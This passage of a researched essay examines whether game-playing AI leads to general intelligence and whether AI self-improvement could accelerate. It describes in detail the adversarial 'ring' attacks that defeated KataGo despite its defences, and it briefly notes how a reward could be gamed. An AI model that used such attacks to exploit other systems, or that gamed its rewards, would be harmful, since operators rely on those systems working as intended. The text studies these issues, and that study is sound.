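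The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived this argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), using Dreyfus's later name for it, the "first-step fallacy". She quoted Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Chollet gave a more precise reason in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. High skill is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, which Chollet defined by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a program that needs 44 million games to master chess may be less intelligent than a child who learns to play tolerably in a few hundred.

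Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess. Simon's prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion. But Deep Blue's success did not carry over to other tasks. Silver and colleagues wrote 20 years later that adapting such programs to other problems required a great deal of human effort. Dreyfus was also wrong to think that the hardest areas of AI would need an entirely different kind of computer, since language models run on digital computers.

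The objection shows only that a first success is weak evidence of how much work remains, not that a particular method can't contribute to further progress. Reinforcement learning, which AlphaZero used, has since become an important part of how developers train general models to reason. Research on games therefore did contribute to general AI, because people applied the method to systems that already had a great deal of knowledge.

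### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

A program can play a game at a superhuman level and still have surprising gaps in what it has learned about that game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

Researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what KataGo would do and where KataGo went wrong. Its first strategy was to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

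A second attacker found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the whole ring.

This attacker won 97.3% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 97% against KataGo should be about 600 points stronger. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker, because it had learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well.

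People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine extra stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur ranking. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he won 14 of 15 games in one series. FAR AI's *Human games* lists his six wins in nine games against a different program, Leela Zero.

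KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered after more training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and added two of their own. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. New attackers broke both this and KataGo's own defence:

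| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Offering KataGo a chance to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
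| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues' third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer designed for images. The ring attack also beat this version, so the original network design probably did not cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that always faces an equally strong opponent that chooses moves in the same way may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

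The defences made KataGo harder to beat, and the attackers needed a lot of training to find its weaknesses. But people learn to handle these rings easily, while KataGo did not learn a general rule about them even from many examples. If a program's knowledge of Go can fail when a familiar shape appears in a slightly different form, there is little reason to expect that knowledge to carry over to other fields.

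### Language models that practise on games

Language models provide better evidence on transfer, meaning improvement on one task from training on another. They can play a game in words and then take a mathematics test, whereas AlphaZero cannot take the test because its only input is a board.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play copies of themselves at three simple games: tic-tac-toe, poker with very few cards, and a negotiation over resources. At each turn the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move. The reward depended only on the game's result, and the training included no mathematics problems.

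Some roles in a game have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, so the training program kept a running average result, b, for each role in each game. It then reinforced the model's reasoning in proportion to R − b, where R is the actual result. If the first player averaged +0.4, a win (+1) would count as only +0.6 and a loss (−1) as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

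The main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. A copy that imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7%, so in this experiment playing helped more than imitating. Liu and colleagues found some of the same reasoning habits in both the games and the mathematics, such as going through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

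The gains depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2 points. Qwen's training on games was very short, at 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 in total. That much tic-tac-toe, poker and bargaining could not have taught it algebra. Qwen must have learned the mathematics in its initial training on text, and the games probably led it to apply that mathematics more carefully.

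### More games and a larger teacher

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) expanded this approach from three games to 29 families of games. A language model wrote the new games, and a second model wrote its own version of each from the same description. The researchers rejected a game if the two versions ever gave different results.

Each model first learned to imitate how a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and then trained by playing against a copy of itself. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic, and keeping track of objects and positions.

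| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. It accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points the smaller Qwen model gained, and self-play added the other 2.4. The larger model could already reason, so much of the gain was ability passed from one general system to another. With the method from *SPIRAL*, self-play on the new games slightly lowered the scores of Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4.

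Games were not always the best training material either. The researchers also had the larger model solve ordinary logic and mathematics problems, and trained the small models on the same amount of those solutions. The smaller Qwen model then scored 60.8%, close to the 62.5% it scored after training on games. Mistral-Nemo scored 53.7%, well above the 47.9% it scored after training on games.

When Li and colleagues kept the moves but removed the larger model's reasoning, the smaller Qwen model's average fell to 28.8%, far below where it had started. So the model learned nothing useful for the other tests from the moves alone. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the original gain came from better reasoning and how much from learning to set out a long answer, because training without the reasoning also taught the model to answer without thinking.

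With the amount of play held constant, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. Scores rose in all four groups of tests, most of all in logic.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a different training method, in which a search program ranks the possible moves and the model learns from the rankings and their consequences. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of its games in unfamiliar settings, up from 15%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. The improvement depended on whether the model could turn the rankings into decisions, and making legal moves or writing longer reasoning was not enough.

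Winning a game can also reinforce tricks that work only in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) therefore proposes giving more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks useful elsewhere. This improved the model's mathematics and programming, but the researchers had to decide what kind of reasoning to favour. Rewarding a program only for winning would not distinguish widely useful reasoning from tricks specific to the game.

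### When the game is chess

Training on chess itself has given less encouraging results. *ChessArena* (2025) describes a model, Qwen3-8B-Chess, trained first on conversations about chess, then on selected games, and finally with reinforcement learning. The paper reports some transfer to mathematics and logic puzzles.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) rewarded other models for good moves, as judged by a chess network, and found that they all levelled off far below expert strength. The researchers suspected that the models had not learned enough about chess before this training, and that reinforcement learning alone might not make up for it. Rewarding only the single best move could make a model incoherent. The paper includes an answer from Llama3.1-8B, trained this way, that had degenerated into a string of unrelated words.

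Good scores on chess tests can also mislead. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a tiny language model with 25 million adjustable numbers that can only solve chess puzzles. It outscored several recent chess-trained language models on beginners' puzzles. A model can therefore do well on such puzzles by matching patterns, without a deeper understanding of the game.

General ability does not automatically bring skill at chess either. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that leading reasoning models still made illegal moves and simple blunders in a 2025 exhibition, although models of that generation had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

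All the models in these transfer experiments began with broad training on text. None of the experiments took an untrained network, taught it only a game, and then found that it could do mathematics. They show that practice at games can improve a system that is already general, which is far from showing that a chess program could become general.

A narrow goal can lead to general ability. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who can do physics. But our ancestors pursued that goal in a varied world, where they had to find food, make tools, and cooperate with or deceive each other. In chess, both the goal and the world are narrow. The results from *GameSmith*, where more kinds of games brought more transfer, suggest that the variety of the world matters a great deal.

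### General models learning unfamiliar games

By 2026 general models were learning new games without the millions of trials that AlphaZero needed. The clearest test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. People can solve all of its games, which are unfamiliar and come with no instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the aim by playing.

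When the foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, the best leading model scored 0.50%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% score is the fairer comparison with other models. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

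The gap between the two scores shows how much the surrounding software matters. Even the lower score weakens the claim that AI systems can learn new skills only through enormous amounts of practice. But neither score is evidence that skill at chess could turn into general ability, because these systems gained their broad abilities first and then used them to learn games.

### The case for learning from experience

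*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes the strongest case that the kind of learning used in games could still lead to general intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, wrote it with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argued that AI systems trained mainly on human writing are running out of high-quality material, and that imitating people cannot by itself take a system far beyond what people know. A system that learns from the results of its own actions can keep producing new material, and that material can become more useful as the system improves.

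Silver and Sutton's example outside games was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, using a program that checks whether each proof is correct. They expected later systems to learn from the real world over months or years. Their reward could come from measurements, such as exam results for a system that teaches or heart rate for one that gives health advice, and people could adjust which measurements count. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to develop AI that learns mainly from experience.

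This proposal addresses each of the method's requirements. MuZero learned to predict the results of its actions, and real-world measurements might replace a game's score. Trials outside a computer would still be slow and expensive, but a system that learned from several tasks at once might need fewer trials for each new task. The transfer experiments give some support to this last idea, but only for models that had already been trained on a broad range of material.

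Mathematics is also unusually favourable, because a computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty. A teaching system might have to wait months for exam results, and it could raise them by coaching pupils for the exam instead of helping them understand the subject. Under Silver and Sutton's plan, people would deal with such problems by giving the system richer surroundings and correcting its reward as it learns. If the plan succeeds, AlphaZero's method will have helped produce a general system, but that system will not have come from a program that only plays chess.

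## Would each improvement make the next one faster?

Even a general system that can do AI research might improve itself slowly. The fourth step of the story requires each improvement to make the next one faster, but the easiest improvements usually come first, leaving harder ones for later. Chess engines can't take this step because they can't do AI research. But people have measured their strength for decades, and now use that record as evidence in the debate over how fast other systems could improve.

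### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the paragraph.

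That conclusion also needs a premise about how large the gains would be and how long each would take. Good had shown only that improvement could continue. If the first machine has an ability of 1, its successor 1.5 and the next 1.75, with each gain half the size of the one before, then every machine designs a better one but none reaches 2.

The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed a premise he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If that is true, the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. Intelligence would grow exponentially if each generation took the same time to build, and faster than that if more intelligent designers also worked faster.

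### A simple growth model

One equation covers all these cases:

dI/dt = c × I^k.

Here, I is a system's ability to design AI, dI/dt is how fast that ability grows, and c sets the initial speed. The exponent k sets how strongly present ability affects further progress. Let I start at 1 and c be 0.1 a year, so ability grows at first by 10% a year.

| k | I after nine years | Time for first doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
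|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 10 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When k is 0.5, the system keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. When k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to ten years, at which point I becomes infinite.

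Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth with a k of 2 can last only until something runs out. The dispute about the intelligence explosion is therefore partly about k and partly about how far ability could rise before growth stopped. Early observations may not settle either point. After three years, I would be 1.32, 1.35 or 1.43 in the three cases, and nobody can measure the ability of AI systems precisely enough to reliably tell these figures apart.

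### Felten's evidence from chess

In 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue that k might be very low. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that the computing power behind chess programs had grown exponentially for more than 30 years and their algorithms had improved at a similar pace, but their Elo ratings had risen only linearly.

Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. The rate of progress would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, dI/dt = c × log(I). A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. In the earlier model, k would be about 0.2 at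 I = 100 and would fall towards zero as I grew.

He found it very plausible that machine design works this way, but did not claim to know it. He concluded that Good was not justified in saying "unquestionably", and that people who expect an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design would not have diminishing returns.

*The Curve of Capability*, a post on a discussion forum, makes the same argument from chess and adds the history of computer Go. For years the strongest Go programs relied on hand-written knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster computer. After programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, each doubling of computing power raised a program's rating by a roughly constant amount. So the return on computing power depended on the method. One commenter gave a more dramatic example from code-breaking. Experts had estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number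 would take hundreds of years even with steadily improving computers, but new algorithms allowed people to do it within a few years.

Chess also lacks the feedback the argument is about. Engineers made the computers faster and programmers improved the algorithms, while the engines contributed almost nothing to either. The straight line shows how much playing strength people got from exponentially growing inputs, but not what would have happened if stronger engines had also been better at designing chips and writing code.

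### Is the line really straight?

Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential progress, and he answered them in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Elo predicts the score between two players from the difference between their ratings. One can instead convert each rating R into 10^(R/400), a scale Felten called ExpElo, and get exactly the same predictions from the ratio of the two numbers. Engines had gained 50 Elo points a year, which raises an ExpElo rating by about 33% a year, so the straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve in ExpElo.

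Felten replied that anybody can turn a line into an exponential, or the reverse, by changing the scale. He thought we should use the scale that best captures what we mean by skill at the task, which for chess was Elo. Chess officials had adopted Elo long before this debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation's player classes are spaced 200 points apart.

Convenience for human tournaments is a weak reason to prefer one scale for measuring how machine intelligence grows. A commenter, Sami Liedes, pointed out that we only have a ranking of players from worse to better, which any number of scales would fit. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program misidentifies.

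For self-improvement, we can measure how much faster research goes when a better system does it, which doesn't require a scale for intelligence. A system that halves the time needed for the next improvement has doubled the speed of research, whatever number we give to its intelligence. Elo ratings don't measure this speedup, because winning more chess games doesn't make research faster.

### The ceiling on chess strength

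Felten also argued that chess ratings would soon stop rising on either scale. Every position has at least one move that leads to the best result obtainable, and nobody can play better than a player who always makes such a move, so that player's rating is the upper limit.

He estimated how close a strong player might be to perfect play. Suppose Alice makes an error on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves. She then makes one error every two games on average, so she plays at least half her games without any. Against a perfect opponent, she breaks even in those games and, at worst, loses all the others, which gives her at least 25% of the points. By the Elo formula, a 25% score corresponds to a gap of about 190 points, so Alice is within about 200 points of perfect play.

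The computer scientist Ken Regan had studied the errors of real chess programs, and his work suggested a rating ceiling of around 3,600. Felten put Stockfish at about 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. At those ratings, AlphaZero would score about 36% against a perfect player. If each program gained 50 points a year, AlphaZero would reach the ceiling in two years and Stockfish in four, so Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years.

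Later ratings don't clearly confirm or refute this prediction. The two estimates of modern Stockfish's strength cited in connection with Carlini's experiment, about 3,300 and about 3,700, fall on opposite sides of the predicted ceiling. Elo predictions also depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every player on a list would leave them unchanged. We therefore can't compare a rating on one list with a ceiling calculated on another.

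Comparing successive versions of the same engine avoids this difficulty. Stockfish 18 is up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, which is almost a year's progress at the old rate. The developers therefore had not run out of improvements when Felten expected them to, although each improvement they find is now very small.

A better test would use positions with seven pieces or fewer, for which tables of perfect play exist. One of Felten's commenters, an International Master in correspondence chess, suggested running engines without the tables and counting their mistakes. This would measure distance from perfection directly, though only in endgames.

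Chess strength has a ceiling, whatever its exact height, because the rules are fixed and the number of positions is finite. AI research must have limits too, set at least by physics, but nobody has estimated them as Regan has for chess, and they could be far above human ability.

### Yudkowsky's three scenarios

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI invests thinking in improving itself, and the outcome depends on how much additional thinking it gets back. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth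 of a second.

The speed of a feedback process depends on both its strength and its delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this idea to a whole AI laboratory. Its model combines the strength of the feedback, the growing difficulty of further progress, and the time before a more capable system speeds up research, including the time needed to train, test and deploy it.

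One of the three possible outcomes Yudkowsky described is a "fizzle", in which exponentially more computing power brings only linear returns, as in Felten's argument. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back log(w) units. If w is 1,000, it gets back 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.

In the "combustion" scenario, AI speeds up a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially. No single system matters much compared with an economy of billions of people, so growth accelerates gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that the summary was fair. Hanson had predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

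The third outcome is the explosion, which Yudkowsky defended with evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not seem to require exponentially more effort. People have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expected it to grow much faster than we have.

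Yudkowsky himself called the comparison of evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified". *The Curve of Capability* explains the same history differently. Our ancestors' brains only tripled in size over five or six million years, but they gained the ability to use symbols. Ape brains were already highly developed in other ways, so adding this one missing ability made an enormous difference. On this account, human evolution was a single jump and gives little reason to expect a series of them. An AI could make a similar jump only if it lacked some comparably important ability, and the post argues that researchers have been working on every promising one.

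The argument about reinvestment doesn't depend on this history. It rests on a real difference between people and programs, but we can't use it to work out the size of the return. Yudkowsky presented that size as an open problem and asked researchers to state their assumptions as formal growth curves, which could be checked against history.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that such feedback is not new. Better robots help make better robots, a larger empire has more soldiers with which to expand, and money earns more money. He argued that in practice these systems improve in a straight line or an S-shaped curve, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks and opposing forces appear. His closest parallel to a self-improving AI was science, and he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

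In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky said a graph of world economic output refuted the general claim. The economy contains many feedback loops and has grown exponentially, because people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Each new scientist has to start learning from nothing, whereas a program can copy what another program knows.

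Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, since the researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their tests. By contrast, he thought that processors a thousand times faster would speed up ordinary researchers' progress by at most five times.

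He replied to the objection that growth always meets a limit by saying that a supernova is not infinitely hot either, but nobody could survive one. A limit is reassuring only if it would stop the program's growth before the program became dangerous.

The growth of world economic output is good evidence against the claim that feedback never produces exponential growth. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the number of people and machines doing the work also grew. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a quantity growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

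### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis needs strong evidence because its claim is extraordinary. Defenders usually describe machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, or as far above us as we are above mice. Reaching that level would require very fast growth through many rounds of improvement, and past acceleration isn't enough evidence that such growth will continue. A model published in 1960 fitted world population growth up to then and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but the growth rate fell.

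Thorstad gives four further reasons to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow down as well:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up the growth in computer chips between 1971 and 2014 took so much additional effort that research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level.
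- **One slow part can hold up the rest.** If a program speeds up nine-tenths of a calculation enormously and cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole calculation becomes at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits.** Transistors have shrunk to about ten times the width of an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- **Better hardware brings smaller gains in ability.** Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

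Chalmers had supported these growth assumptions by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of the kind. He argued that a small difference between designers had made a huge difference to what they designed. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to do what he did.

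In a more detailed model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard it is to increase intelligence further. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) shows that if recalcitrance stays constant and the AI's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and the AI improves at a constant rate, which corresponds to a k of 0. Benthall argues that recalcitrance would become very high for prediction, an ability that almost any task requires. An AI can't make its calculations more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from the outside world.

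Benthall's limits show where improvement must stop, but not how far present systems are from that point. As Yudkowsky's remark about supernovae suggests, an AI could become dangerous long before it calculated perfectly. Thorstad's argument avoids this weakness, because falling research productivity slows progress well before it reaches a limit. He also points out that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining discoveries easier.

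But Thorstad's evidence comes from fields such as drug discovery and wheat breeding, where the product doesn't do the research. Chips help engineers design new chips, but people have done most of the thinking. If better AI meant more or better researchers, each discovery could take far more work than the last and still arrive sooner. Many models of an intelligence explosion already assume diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges.

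### How research can get harder and still speed up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when growth in research capacity would outweigh the growing difficulty of research. They start with a standard economic model of innovation:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing power. By one measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

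Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If the number of researchers stays the same, A grows with an exponent of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This is k in the earlier model, and since it is below 1, growth slows down. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling A doubles their effective number. L then grows in proportion to A, and the exponent becomes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so growth accelerates even though each improvement is just as hard to find as before.

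Growth in this case accelerates if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would make 50 times as much progress. That implies a λ of about 0.57, so growth would accelerate only if β were lower than that.

If AI systems do only part of the research, r has to be higher. The full condition multiplies r by two other numbers. One measures how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and the other measures how strongly AI's capability responds to greater algorithmic efficiency. The product must exceed 1 for progress to speed up without more people or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "self-sustaining acceleration". They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

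One can estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. The published figures leave a wide range for r. Suppose that staff make up a third of research spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, while computing power makes up the rest and grows 3.3-fold, in line with estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Then r is about 0.8 if efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, 1.0 if it triples and 2.1 if it improves tenfold. Published estimates of efficiency growth are as low as 2.5-fold a year and as high as tenfold, partly because they measure different parts of the process.

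### How much AI research AI systems do

By autumn 2026, AI companies were reporting that their systems did a substantial share of their research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these reports. Anthropic said that in August its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

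In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a news report on the paper, 董静 adds that AI wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic accepted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Google said AI was involved in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas.

The companies reported all these figures about themselves, using their own categories. None of the figures measures how much research has sped up. If Anthropic's systems did their 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger if the systems also did useful work that nobody had time for before, or smaller if checking their work took a lot of time. By the same calculation, AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast.

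The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more striking than the level. It may slow, since companies probably automate the easiest tasks first. But automating even a large share of the work speeds up research only modestly until people have very little left to do, so a modest speedup today does not rule out a large one later.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the feedback in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared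 with the roughly four times needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

So the feedback seemed too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. But it was getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out that it would cross the threshold soon. They stressed that the data and the model were very uncertain. The 9% depends on reports of engineers' productivity, and nobody outside the companies has good figures for how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AIs that do research. The estimate also leaves out the slower feedback from AI revenue, which companies can spend on more chips.

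Two of the paper's nine authors work at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR (2026) warned when introducing the research that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which has been happening for a long time. The strictest requires AI to do all the work of improving AI, and this had not happened at Anthropic by August 2026.

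### A forecast for full automation

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an "intelligence explosion" as years of AI progress happening in months or less. This is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. A year of research at ten times the usual speed, followed by a slowdown, would meet their definition but fall far short of the growth Thorstad thinks unlikely.

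The paper's main argument is that AI systems that do research can be copied. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems. According to 董静, the paper estimates that a leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if AI matched those researchers' ability and cost about as much to run as current models.

A reader suggested to Felten that chess engines could still cause an intelligence explosion after reaching perfect play, because people could make unlimited copies of them. Felten answered that nobody makes millions of perfect chess players because doing so would change so little. But copies of an AI that does research could divide up a research programme and improve the next system.

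The paper also draws on historical studies of three areas of AI research, whose central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI systems did all the research and those returns continued, progress could be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

This forecast depends on demanding conditions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback from AI that does part of the work, while Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI did all of it, so both could be right. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the paper acknowledges that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. InfoCom also reports that the co-authors from AI companies signed in a personal capacity.

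Hardware may be the most serious of these obstacles. An AI researcher needs computing power both to think and to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products. A million new AI researchers sharing the same computers might come up with far more ideas without being able to test many more of them. Whether better thinking can replace experiments is therefore crucial, and the one attempt to measure this from company data was inconclusive.

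Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) predicts that losses of this kind will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. It says that AI models will become central to their own development, with momentous results, but that more of the effort will go into repeated or wasted work as developers add agents and computing power. This prediction is based on experience of building models, not measurement, and the losses could shrink as agents get better at working together.

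### A burst instead of an explosion

Feedback strong enough to speed up progress may later weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a "growth spurt" could end. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts its cost by 99%, but the other costs as much as before, so training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. AlphaEvolve's faster code saved so little of Gemini's training time for the same reason.

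Some processes also have a known limit. If code already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI may help most with this kind of improvement, because a computer can quickly check whether code runs faster. Better basic designs for a model take longer to test, but they may offer much larger gains.

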